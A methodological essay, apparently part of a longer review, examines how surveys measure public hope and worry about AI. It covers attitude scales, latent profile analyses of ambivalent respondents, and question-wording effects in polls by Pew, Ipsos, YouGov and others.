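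The positive and negative halves of the scale seem to be almost unrelated among Chinese nurses. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 878 nurses and reports alphas of 0.952 for the positive half and 0.955 for the negative half, but only 0.903 for all 20 statements together, after reversal of the negative answers. Combining two sets of statements that measure the same thing normally raises alpha, because longer scales are more reliable. Here the combined alpha is lower, and the three figures together imply a correlation close to zero between the halves. *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses* used a 15-statement Chinese version and reports corresponding alphas of 0.928, 0.927 and 0.865, which also imply a correlation close to zero.

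A correlation near zero could mean that many nurses are both hopeful and worried while many others are neither. Zeng and colleagues' questionnaire reached the nurses through their nursing directors and head nurses, so some may have hurried through it and ticked much the same answer to everything, which would also pull the correlation towards zero.

### Scales with one score

The AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4), the most often translated one-dimensional scale, began with five statements. In *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini (2023) asked 230 British adults to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 10. Four statements were favourable: that AI will improve the respondent's life, that it will improve their work, that they expect to use it, and that it is good for humanity.

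Grassini tested four favourable statements about AI and a fifth saying that AI technology is a threat to humans. Exploratory analysis produced two factors instead of one, mainly because of the threat statement. The favourable statements correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, but the threat statement, with its answers reversed, correlated with them at only 0.15 to 0.34. Grassini removed it, which raised Cronbach's alpha from 0.83 to 0.90, and a single factor then fitted the answers of 300 American adults almost perfectly.

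AIAS-4 therefore became one-dimensional by dropping its only statement about harm. Grassini suggests that respondents may have misunderstood the statement, or that it measured fear of AI and not a general attitude. The first explanation is plausible, since a lone reversed statement is easy to misread. The second implies that fear is a separate dimension, as developers of two-dimensional scales believe. AIAS-4 is a sensible short measure of hope, but Denise scores as high on it as Karl, and Owen scores as low as Ruth. Its good fit does not show whether hope and worry are opposites.

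A better case for one dimension comes from ATTARI-12, a scale that kept its negative statements. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attitudes towards AI* that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of one spectrum. Their scale has six positive and six negative statements, divided equally among beliefs, feelings and intentions to act. They tested it on 490 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and alpha was 0.93. When 150 German students answered a translation twice, about a month apart, their scores had a correlation of 0.80.

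A single factor fitted the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.85. When Stein and colleagues added a second factor that affected only the negative statements, the CFI rose to 0.98. They interpret this second factor as an effect of wording. The general factor accounted for 79% of the variation the model explained and the wording factor for 21%, so they describe the scale as essentially one-dimensional.

The 21% is an average over all 12 statements, although the extra factor affects only six. The published loadings imply that this factor accounts for about 42% of the explained variation in those six. They also imply a correlation of about −0.76 between the positive and negative halves, once random error is removed. This is much closer to −1 than the Spanish result, and a single ATTARI-12 score fairly summarizes which way someone leans. But a lot of the variation in answers to the negative statements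 still can't be predicted from answers to the positive ones.

Some of the difference between scales probably comes from their statements. Stein and colleagues set out to write a one-dimensional scale from aversion to enthusiasm. If a statement is that AI does more harm than good, respondents have to weigh the two sides, and their answers will tend to fall along one dimension. If separate statements are that AI will cure diseases and that it will eliminate jobs, respondents can agree with both.

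A longer list of topics produces even more factors. In *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, Urbina and Smirnov (2024) analysed more than 50 questions that Pew had put to over 5,000 Americans in November 2021 and extracted 12 factors. Four of these concerned facial recognition, covering public surveillance, bias, policing and commercial uses. Such technology-specific factors are to be expected, because Pew asked about several specific technologies.

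### Whether negative wording creates the second dimension

Stein and colleagues' explanation is a serious objection to every two-dimensional scale. A second factor can appear even if hope and worry are perfect opposites, because some respondents tend to agree with every statement or don't notice when a statement runs in the opposite direction from the one before it.

A rough calculation shows how strong a habit of agreeing would have to be. It assumes that hope and worry are perfect opposites, that random error has been removed, and that the habit is the only other influence on the answers. If the habit accounts for a share *h* of the variation, the correlation between the hope and worry halves is *h* − (1 − *h*), or 2*h* − 1.

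| Scale and sample | Correlation between the halves | Share of variation the habit would need to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATTARI-12, US online workers | about −0.76 | 12% |
| GAAIS, Spanish volunteers | −0.48 | 26% |
| GAAIS, Chinese nurses | about 0 | 50% |

A habit of agreeing could easily explain 12% of the variation, so the American data are compatible with a single dimension. To explain 26%, the habit would have to be strong, but not implausibly so. If it explained 50%, it would affect the answers as much as the nurses' actual opinions of AI, and the questionnaire would be nearly useless as a measure of anything.

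Fit statistics cannot show whether the extra factor in Stein and colleagues' model reflects wording or a real worry about AI that the positive statements miss, because the model would fit exactly as well either way. Arees and colleagues found that the negative half of GAAIS had a correlation of 0.80 with fear on the ATAI scale and only 0.46 with acceptance, after reversing the negative answers. One would expect this result if both scales measure worry, but also if the same people agree with everything on both.

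A researcher could test whether the second factor reflects wording or worry by adding favourable statements about harm, such as "AI is safe". If the factor reflects wording, answers to this statement should correlate most strongly with answers to the statements about benefits. If it reflects worry, they should correlate most strongly, and negatively, with answers to "AI is dangerous". GAAIS can't provide this test, because its positive half covers benefits and its negative half covers concerns.

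In the evidence so far, people who hope for more from AI tend to worry less about it, but in most of these samples the link is much weaker than it would be if hope and worry were true opposites. Part of the gap is probably due to wording, though nobody has established how much. Until someone does, it is safer to keep separate scores for hope and worry, because researchers can combine them later but can't recover them from a total.

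### Adding up both halves

Some researchers combine positive and negative scores, even on a scale designed to keep them apart. Arees and colleagues report that the developers of GAAIS do not recommend a single total. Researchers who calculate one usually reverse the scores on the negative items, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2, and then add up all the scores.

A questionnaire might contain one positive and one negative statement about AI, each answered on a five-point scale. A respondent who strongly agrees with both scores 6, because the answers 5 and 5 become 5 and 1 when the negative statement is reversed. A respondent who is neutral on both (3 and 3) also scores 6, and so does one who strongly disagrees with both (1 and 1, which become 1 and 5). All three get the same score, even though the first may be deeply torn about AI and the other two may have hardly any feelings about it.

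With the full GAAIS the result is odder still, because there are 12 positive statements and only eight negative ones.

| Answers to the positive and negative statements | Total for one of each | Total for all 20 (range 20 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5, strong agreement with everything | 6 | 68 |
| 3 and 3, neutral on everything | 6 | 60 |
| 1 and 1, strong disagreement with everything | 6 | 52 |
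| 5 and 1, as favourable as possible | 10 | 100 |
| 1 and 5, as unfavourable as possible | 2 | 20 |

A respondent who strongly agrees with every hope and every fear gets a total of 68, which looks like a mildly positive attitude. A respondent who is neutral about every benefit but disagrees with every concern also gets 68. Zeng and colleagues (2025) report an average total of 69.33 for their 878 nurses, but one can't tell from that average whether the typical nurse was torn about AI or mildly comfortable with it. They then use the total to explain which nurses intend to use AI, though the study's alphas suggest that the total mixes two nearly unrelated things.

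Some studies still combine positive and negative attitudes into one score. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses*, praise GAAIS for covering both positive and negative attitudes, and in the same paragraph describe a total from 20 to 100 on which higher means more positive. Their main analysis maps the links between parts of the questionnaires and does not depend on this total. *The Associations of AI Literacy, AI Self-Efficacy and AI Attitudes*, a study of nursing students, uses a different scale and adds the scores on eight positive statements to the reversed scores on five negative ones. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*, a clinical trial protocol, combines acceptance and fear on the ATAI into one average.

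A total score is defensible when the researcher only wants to know which way people lean and the scale's developers built it for that purpose, as with ATTARI-12. It is much less defensible when the two halves of the scale barely correlate, because a difference in the total might then come from either half.

Other researchers follow the developers' advice. *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* cites it as the reason for analysing the two halves separately. The scores are still easy to misread because the usual instructions reverse the scoring of the negative half. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* explains that a high score on this half means greater tolerance of AI's limitations. An ambivalent person therefore scores high on the positive half and low on the negative half, while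 someone who scores high on both is enthusiastic about AI.

### Sorting respondents into groups

With two separate scores, researchers can look for ambivalent people, and many do so by *latent class analysis*. The method assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few types of people, each with its own typical answers. A computer searches for the types, and the size of each, that best reproduce the data, first with two types, then three, and so on. *Latent profile analysis* does the same with average scores in place of answer categories. In both methods, the researcher uses statistical criteria and judgement to decide how many groups to keep, then names them.

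The groups' names may be misleading, because the method produces only patterns of answers. It can also divide people into groups when no natural groups exist. Height varies smoothly, for example, but a researcher could still sort people into short, medium and tall.

Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, provide the clearest set of definitions. They analysed how 2,700 people in a nationally representative US survey rated the risks and benefits of AI, and identified five groups:

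- The *negative* see more risk than benefit.
- The *ambivalent* see high risks and high benefits.
- The *tepid* see slightly more benefit than risk.
- The *ambiguous* see moderate risks and moderate benefits.
- The *indifferent* see low risks and low benefits.

This grouping separates ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent respondents, who might all give a middle answer to a bipolar question. The separate group for people with moderate views is particularly useful, since other researchers have counted such people as ambivalent.

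*Perils, power and promises* (Shum and Lau, 2024) surveyed 740 smartphone users aged 45 and over in Hong Kong in June 2023. It used GAAIS but found three factors (the dangers of AI, its power and its promise), whereas the scale's developers had found two. Profile analysis classed 18.4% of respondents as "enthusiasts", 12.3% as "skeptics" and 69.3% as "indecisive", who were moderate on all three factors. Shum and Lau conclude that most middle-aged and older adults in Hong Kong hold an ambivalent view of AI.

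The data do not show that the 69.3% of respondents with moderate scores are ambivalent. Ambivalence requires both positive and negative evaluations of some strength, and a moderate score can come from someone who has mild opinions, is unsure, or chooses the middle of every scale to finish sooner. A moderate average can also result from strong agreement with some statements about dangers and strong disagreement with others. Some of the 69.3% may well be ambivalent, but under Bao and colleagues' definitions the group as a whole is "ambiguous".

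*Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students* (Armagan-Bogatekin, 2026) repeats this description, citing the Hong Kong study as evidence of a large group with simultaneously positive and negative views. However, its own analysis of 286 psychology students and trainee psychotherapists separated ambivalent respondents from moderate ones. It found four groups based on general attitudes to AI. "Ambivalent evaluators", who recognised AI's potential but were concerned about risk and over-reliance, made up 8.8%, or about 25 people. "Uniformly moderate responders" made up 37.3%. Another 12% were negative, and 41.9% gave low-to-moderate answers that varied from one statement to the next.

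Even the 37.3% may be too high. Armagan-Bogatekin coded missing answers as 3, the middle of a five-point scale, so a person who skipped a question counted as moderate. This could matter a lot, because the analysis included people whom the original researchers had left out for not finishing the survey or for failing attention checks. The data are also old for this subject, since the original researchers collected them between October 2022 and January 2023, shortly before and after ChatGPT's release.

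A more recent study found a similarly small group with high scores on both sides. Song, Hu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Positive or Negative*, surveyed 379 first-year business students in China in April and May 2026. They measured how capable and humanlike the students thought AI was, how confident they were of using it creatively, and how anxious they felt about using it and about its effect on their careers. Four profiles emerged:

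| Profile | Share | Typical scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-Perception High-Vigilance | 6.1% | Well above average on everything, including threat |
| Anxious Acceptance | 37.5% | About average on capability and confidence, above average on threat |
| Low-Perception Detached | 37.2% | Below average on everything |
| Positive Empowerment | 19.2% | High on capability and confidence, lowest on threat |

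Seven profiles did best on one statistical criterion, but on another there was no reason to use more than four. The 6.1% amounts to 23 students. Before the analysis, Song and colleagues removed eight students with unusual combinations of scores. This is common practice, but it is a slight problem here because the analysis was meant to find such students.

Another difficulty is that someone can believe AI is capable without viewing it favourably. A student may fear for their career because AI is so capable. Song and colleagues recognise this and treat confidence in using AI creatively as the clearest sign of a positive attitude. Such confidence is closer to hope, but it is still a belief about oneself, and a student who is good at using AI could still wish it didn't exist.

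Two weeks later, the students reported how actively they were preparing for their careers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The group with high scores on both capability and threat averaged 4.22, and the detached group averaged 3.41. A bipolar question might have hidden this difference by putting many students from both groups in the middle. A difference like this would justify a second scale. However, part of the gap may reflect answering habits, because students who tend to choose high numbers would land in the high group and also report a lot of career preparation.

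### Why the shares differ so much

The share of people with mixed feelings ranges from about 6% to 69% across these studies. Some of the range reflects real differences between Chinese first-year students and older adults in Hong Kong, but much of it comes from how the researchers define mixed feelings. In Song and colleagues' data alone, the share is 6.1% if ambivalence means high scores on both sides, and 43.6% if the "Anxious Acceptance" students are also counted.

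The cutoff for "high" has an even larger effect. In a hypothetical population, hope and worry each follow a bell curve, with the correlation of −0.48 that Arees and colleagues found in Spain. If "high" means above average, 17% of people are high on both. The share drops to about 4% if the cutoff is half a standard deviation above average, and to less than 0.5% if it is a full standard deviation above.

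All three cut-offs are also relative. Song and colleagues standardised their scores, so "high" in their study means high for that group of students. In a population where nearly everyone was both enthusiastic and frightened, someone slightly less so would look detached. Estimating the share of the public with strong mixed feelings requires a fixed standard, such as agreement with both positive and negative statements, and a representative sample. Of the four groupings described here, only Bao and colleagues' comes from a nationally representative survey.

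Latent class analysis adds further variation because it fits the boundaries between groups to each sample. Song and colleagues' model also assumed that scores are unrelated within each profile. Since the ratings of AI's capability were strongly correlated across the sample, the model could only account for the correlation through profiles that were high or low on all of them at once. A simpler method, publishing the full table of positive scores against negative scores, would make studies easier to compare. Readers could then apply the same cut-off to every study and see how much the results change when they move it.

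## Experiments on question wording and interviews about the answers

The wording of a question can change people's answers, whereas a cut-off changes only how researchers classify people who have already answered. Researchers can measure the effect of wording with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which they randomly split a sample in half and give each half a different version of a question. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same proportions of Denises, Karls, Ruths and Owens. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

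A split ballot needs a large sample. With 1,000 people in each half and answers near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points. The method also compares only groups, so it can show that a new wording moved 15% of people into the middle but can't identify them.

### Middle answers

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported many of the classic experiments in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one series, interviewers offered a middle answer to half of the respondents. The other half heard only the two sides and could give a middle answer only by volunteering it. Offering the middle answer typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The offer drew people from both sides in roughly equal proportion, so the balance between the sides usually changed little.

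Suppose that when people have to choose, 60% say they are concerned about AI and 40% say they are excited. If a middle answer attracts 20% of the sample by drawing equal proportions of both groups, as Schuman and Presser describe, about 48% will say they are concerned and 32% excited, which is still three to two. This supports the case for a single question when a pollster only wants to know which way the public leans. But the size of the middle group depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle answer, so it is a poor estimate of how many people have mixed feelings.

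Schuman and Presser also found that offering a middle answer had more influence on people who felt less strongly about the issue. That suggests a middle answer attracts more people like Owen than people like Denise, although Denise might also say she doesn't feel strongly if she thinks the question is about her overall verdict.

For *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith had interviewers ask people who answered "neither" whether they held a view in the middle or had no opinion. The great majority said they had no opinion. The researchers call these answers "face-saving don't knows", because saying "neither" is less embarrassing than admitting ignorance. Such answers were most common among people who said they were interested in the topic, perhaps because admitting ignorance would embarrass them more.

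Polls on AI show signs of the same behaviour. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens how positive or negative they felt about AI. Of these, 33% said "neither positive nor negative" and only 3% said "don't know". When asked next whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks, 19% said they didn't know. At least 16% therefore gave an answer about their feelings but didn't know whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They may have had real feelings about something they couldn't assess, but some of them probably said "neither" because they had no opinion.

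The result of Sturgis and his colleagues is harder to apply to Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". A person with no opinion can truthfully say "neither", but "equally" suggests that they have both feelings. Denise does have both, so "equally" describes her well and "neither" does not. A pollster with room for only one question could offer both answers, so that Denise and Owen could choose different ones.

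Some researchers leave out the neutral option. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, asked participants about remote work on a four-point scale with no midpoint, citing research that people use the midpoint to avoid thinking. The experimenter needed to know whether each essay matched its writer's own opinion, so making everyone choose a side was reasonable. In a poll about AI, the same kind of scale would count Denise as either an enthusiast or a critic.

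### Answer order and the tendency to agree

The order of the answers can also affect which one people choose. People who read a list on a screen tend to favour the answers near the top, while those who hear it over the phone tend to favour the last ones, which they remember best. Pollsters therefore vary the order. The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) puts "more excited than concerned" first for some respondents and "more concerned than excited" first for others, so any advantage of coming first should cancel out.

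"Equally concerned and excited" always comes last, however, so the rotation doesn't balance out any effect of its position. Most members of Pew's panel answer online, where coming last may slightly reduce the answer's share. For its February 2026 question about AI's impact on society, Pew reverses the order of all five answers for some respondents, which keeps "equally positive and negative" third, and adds "not sure" at the end after a blank line. The two middle answers therefore differ in position as well as wording, so their shares aren't directly comparable.

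A larger problem, in both polls and questionnaire scales, is that people tend to agree with statements. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. Another random group got the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed with that too. At least 17% of the public must therefore have been willing to agree with either one.

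Many questions about AI ask people whether they agree with a statement. The *AI Monitor 2025* (Ipsos, 2025) asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Among Americans, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. Ipsos did not give a random half of the sample the reverse statement. If even a tenth of the sample would have agreed with whichever version they were given, the public may lean towards seeing more drawbacks than benefits.

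Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed that AI products and services made them nervous and, in a separate statement, excited, so someone who agrees with most statements will appear to be both. Asking, for example, "How worried are you?", with answers from "not at all" to "very", reduces this problem because there is no claim to agree with.

### Experiments on questions about AI

Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions. But the best-known wording experiment on AI, part of Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2,000 Americans, found almost no effect. Each respondent saw one of three statements, chosen at random. The questionnaire is in *Appendix B*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

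| Statement | Number of people | Totally agree or tend to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is a technology that requires careful management | 667 | 84% |
| Robots are technologies that require careful management | 677 | 82% |
| AI and robots are technologies that require careful management | 656 | 82% |

The statistical tests in GovAI's *Appendix C* found no significant difference between the three versions, but "AI" and "robots" may not be interchangeable in every survey. Few people would object to careful management of any powerful technology, and when more than 80% agree with every version, there is little room for a difference to appear. Karl and Ruth could also both agree with the statement for different reasons, Karl because he wants AI to succeed and Ruth because she wants to prevent a disaster.

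A second experiment in the same survey found that the terms meant different things to people. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each respondent one of four terms: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. They then listed ten technologies and asked which ones use it. Of the respondents asked about AI, 40% thought that industrial robots use it, while 68% of those asked about robotics thought that industrial robots use robotics. For Google Search, the figures were 36% for AI and 52% for automation. The term made a significant difference for nine of the ten technologies, all except social robots. People can therefore have different things in mind and still give the same answer to a question that is easy to agree with.

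A third experiment varied the time frame in a question about whether automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate. Some people saw no time frame, and others saw 10, 20 or 50 years. This made no significant difference either, and about a quarter of respondents in every group said they did not know. Naming a more powerful technology made a bigger difference. The same 2,000 people supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing AI, by an average of 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This was a comparison within people, not a split ballot, but it suggests that the technology named in a question matters more than small changes in how the question is phrased.

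The first polls on pausing AI development also gave fairly stable results. In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause, YouGov tried three framings and found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition. Support was 60% even in a framing that included a short case against a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 US adults a more neutral version. It referred to "some" technology leaders who had signed the letter, rather than more than a thousand as in one of YouGov's framings, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral. The more neutral wording may have reduced support, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version.

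On the general question of good and harm, however, Rethink Priorities got a very different result from an earlier poll by Monmouth University.

| US poll, 2023 | More good than harm | Equal | More harm than good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monmouth University, January | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 48% | 19% | 31% |

Monmouth described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of frightening machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who saw slightly more good than harm could say so instead of choosing between a strong-sounding answer and the middle. If this is why the middle group shrank from 46% to 19%, many of Monmouth's "equal" answers came from people with a mild preference, not from people who were ambivalent or indifferent.

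However, these polls used separate samples rather than random halves of one sample, and another question suggests how much this matters. Both organisations asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%. Since nearly the same question produced a 15-point gap, wording probably does not explain all of the 39-point gap in the share expecting more good than harm.

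Rethink Priorities also changed the wording of a concern-only question. YouGov had asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. As Rethink Priorities points out, those people could have meant that they thought it likely, that they thought it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. A person can consider something a serious concern without often worrying about it, so the choice between "concerned" and "worried" may affect which respondents appear ambivalent.

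More recent experiments have mostly varied what people read before they answer. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading one of five randomly assigned packets of articles. The packets differed in the technology they covered and in whether they described it in human terms, and one contained only articles about severe risks to society. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's effects on the environment as good or bad to 2,142 Americans. Such experiments show how information changes attitudes, but they don't compare ways of measuring attitudes.

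The most direct test of whether the middle answer measures ambivalence would be to randomly assign half of a sample to Pew's bipolar question and the other half to separate ratings of hope and worry about AI. No published experiment appears to have done this. Suppose 38% of the first half chose "equally", while in the second half 30% rated both feelings high and 5% rated both low. The share choosing "equally" would then be a fair rough estimate of the share who are ambivalent. If instead 10% rated both high and 25% rated both low, it would greatly overstate ambivalence.

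Such an experiment would still not show which people choose the middle answer. To find out, researchers would also have to ask the first half for the separate ratings later in the survey, after enough unrelated questions that people are no longer thinking about their first answer.

### What "AI" brings to mind

Pollsters often keep their questions about AI broad on purpose. Eileen Yam of Pew said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" when it surveys the general public. She thinks of her retired aunt, who might reasonably ask what "data" or "patterns" means. Broad questions are easier to answer, but respondents have to decide for themselves what they are judging.

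In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults what type of AI first comes to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten mentioned chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 4% gave a negative opinion of AI. Two people with similar attitudes to chatbots and robots may give opposite answers about "AI" if one thinks of a helpful chatbot and the other thinks of a killer robot.

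Defining AI in the questionnaire may not help much. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot with 1,300 Americans, run before an eight-country survey in 2019, that compared a version with a definition of AI to one without. The answers to later questions were similar. Even with a definition, people still have to decide whether to judge AI's effect on their own lives or on everyone's.

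### Why Ipsos and Pew seemed to disagree in 2025

Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, argues that this choice explains why two polls differed. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on AI's benefits and drawbacks, at 42% to 41%. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited than concerned. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults whose demographics matched the census. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about.

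Most respondents had thought only of effects on individuals, such as whether AI saves them time or helps them find information. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society. They mentioned job losses most often, followed closely by privacy and surveillance.

| What people had considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
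| Some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

The difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. The lead for disagreement in the second group is less certain, because with only about 180 people, chance could easily produce an eight-point gap even if opinion were evenly split.

Second Raven concludes that the results were "determined entirely by what the respondent was thinking about". The study can't establish this, because it didn't randomly assign people to think about individuals or society. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how often they use AI or how secure their jobs are. People's attitudes could also have influenced what they said they were thinking about. The interview came after the answer, so a person who already disliked AI may have looked for reasons and found job losses and surveillance, while a person who liked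 it had no need to look beyond their own experience.

The effect of a question's scope is clearer in surveys that ask the same people about themselves and about society. Gottfried and colleagues report that 40% of US adults expect AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expect it to be positive. For the impact on them personally, 31% expect it to be negative and 23% positive. Ipsos found a similar pattern for work across 30 countries. There, 38% expected AI to make their own job better and 16% expected it to make their job worse, but only 31% expected the job market to improve and 35% expected it to get worse.

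Scope therefore matters, but perhaps less than Second Raven's results suggest. In Pew's survey, negative answers exceed positive ones by 24 points for society and by 8 points for respondents personally, a difference of 16 points. The same balance differs by 60 points between Second Raven's two groups. The questions are not the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the contrast between the groups comes from who was in them.

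In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI. People may also see more risk, less benefit or both when a question asks about society instead of themselves. A bipolar question would show only that the balance had become more negative, while separate ratings could show whether risk, benefit or both had changed.

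Second Raven's own figures also count against its explanation. Its respondents agreed with the Ipsos statement by 50% to 20%. Second Raven calls this result familiar, but Ipsos had found twice as much disagreement. No mixture of Second Raven's two groups could reproduce the Ipsos result. Even if everyone had considered society, only 39% would have disagreed, and agreement would have dropped to 31%. Pew's 10% is even further away. Differences in the samples or answer options, or the nearly seven months between the Ipsos and Second Raven surveys, must account for some of the gap.

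Part of the contrast arises because Second Raven leaves out the 38% of Pew's respondents who were equally concerned and excited, a figure reported in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Together with the 10% who were more excited than concerned, they bring the share who expressed at least as much excitement as concern to 48%. A contrast remains even with the middle group included, since all 38% would have to lean towards excitement to produce a near tie. But "50% to 10%" makes the public sound much more one-sided than Pew found it to be.

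The two polls differed in several ways at once, as other questions from the same year make clear.

| Question to Americans, 2025 | Favourable | Unfavourable | Middle answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos: AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% | not reported |
| Ipsos: AI products and services make me excited, or nervous (two statements) | 38% | 64% | not reported |
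| YouGov: benefits and drawbacks of AI for society | 25% | 36% | 20% |
| YouGov: positive or negative feelings about AI | 24% | 38% | 33% |
| Pew: increased use of AI in daily life | 10% | 50% | 38% |

The first two rows come from the same people, who judged the same products and services. They were evenly split on benefits and drawbacks, yet far more of them were nervous than excited. Asking about feelings instead of benefits was therefore enough to produce much of the contrast with Pew. However, YouGov's question about feelings and its question about benefits gave almost the same balance, which doesn't fit the explanation that Americans' feelings about AI are simply more negative than their beliefs.

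The choice of words may be the reason. "Excited" is a strong term, and someone can feel positive about a useful tool without being excited by it. "Nervous" and "concerned" are easier to agree with, since a sensible person might be a little nervous about any powerful new technology. If so, a question that contrasts excitement with concern will tend to make the public look more negative than one that contrasts positive with negative feelings. A split ballot could test this by changing "excited" to "hopeful" for a random half of respondents.

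### Hopes and fears in respondents' own words

Open questions let people mention both positive and negative feelings without choosing from a list. In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues, working at Google with Ipsos, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries. One question asked what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". Coders could give each answer several labels, and the researchers then combined the labels into four groups. The groups were worrying (22.7% of respondents), exciting (18.9%), useful (12.2%) and futuristic (24.4%), and 34.9% of respondents fell into none of them.

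Some people clearly expressed mixed feelings. An American wrote, "A little excitement and a little terror". A Canadian hoped for breakthroughs in many fields but expected people to lose jobs and privacy. These answers are good evidence that individuals can be ambivalent, because each person gave both sides in one reply without being asked for both.

They were a minority, however. The five percentages add up to 113%, so at most about 13% of respondents can have been in more than one group, and some of those combined "useful" with "exciting" or "futuristic". This probably underestimates ambivalence, because people who type a few words in a survey tend to give the first thing that occurs to them, and someone who writes "scary" may also have hopes they didn't mention.

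A closed question in the same survey drew far more answers between positive and negative. Across the eight countries, 41% of those who had heard of AI said it would be good or bad for society depending on what happens, and 12% said it would be good and bad in roughly even amounts. The share answering "depends" ranged from 26% in India to 60% in South Korea. Some people's feelings also differed from their expectations, as 13% of those whose open answers expressed worry expected AI to be mostly good for society. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it took place more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Its online panels also represented the public less well in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

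A list of feelings takes less work to analyse than open answers and can still let people choose more than one. When YouGov (2026) let Americans tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These add up to 139%, so many people must have ticked at least two. But all three words express wariness, so overlap between them is not evidence of mixed feelings. A more useful figure would be the share of people who ticked both a wary word and a hopeful one.

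Some researchers ask every participant about both fears and hopes. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, recruited 330 US participants through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and matched them to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Each participant rated their fear of AI from 0 to 10 and described a fear on a black card, and did the same for hope on a white card. The researchers grouped the answers into 86 distinct fears and 75 hopes. Job loss was the largest theme, followed by better social services, especially medicine. In medicine, people hoped for cures and better diagnoses but also worried about mistakes.

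This design links a hope and a fear to the same person, as a measure of ambivalence must. Since the cards asked for one of each, the written answers can't show how many people would have mentioned both unprompted. The two ratings are more informative, because a participant could enter 0 for either. However, Moreira and colleagues subtracted fear from hope and report an average difference of 0.8 in favour of hope. The standard deviations they give for subgroups show how much this difference varied, not how high the two ratings were. The average would be about 0.8 if everyone rated hope at 8 and fear at about 7, or if everyone rated hope at 1 and fear at almost 0. It could even come from a sample made up entirely of people like Karl and Ruth. The researchers have published the anonymised data, so anyone could count how many participants gave high ratings to both.

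The open answers in a Pew Research Center (2025) survey have a similar limit. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 US adults to rate AI's benefits and risks for society and describe them in their own words. In one random half of the sample, 687 people rated the benefits as high or very high and gave their main reason. Of these, 41% said AI would make people more efficient and 23% said it would expand human and technological abilities. The published table covers only reasons for hope, so it doesn't show how many of the 687 were also afraid. Pew could find out from its own data, since the same people also rated the risks.

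Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, by contrast, did link each person's hopes to their fears. The average correlation between a hope and its matching fear was 0.25. For example, suppose 30% of people mention a hope and 30% mention the matching fear. If the two were unrelated, 9% would mention both. With a correlation of 0.25, about 14% would, so slightly more than half of the people who mention the hope would still not mention the fear.

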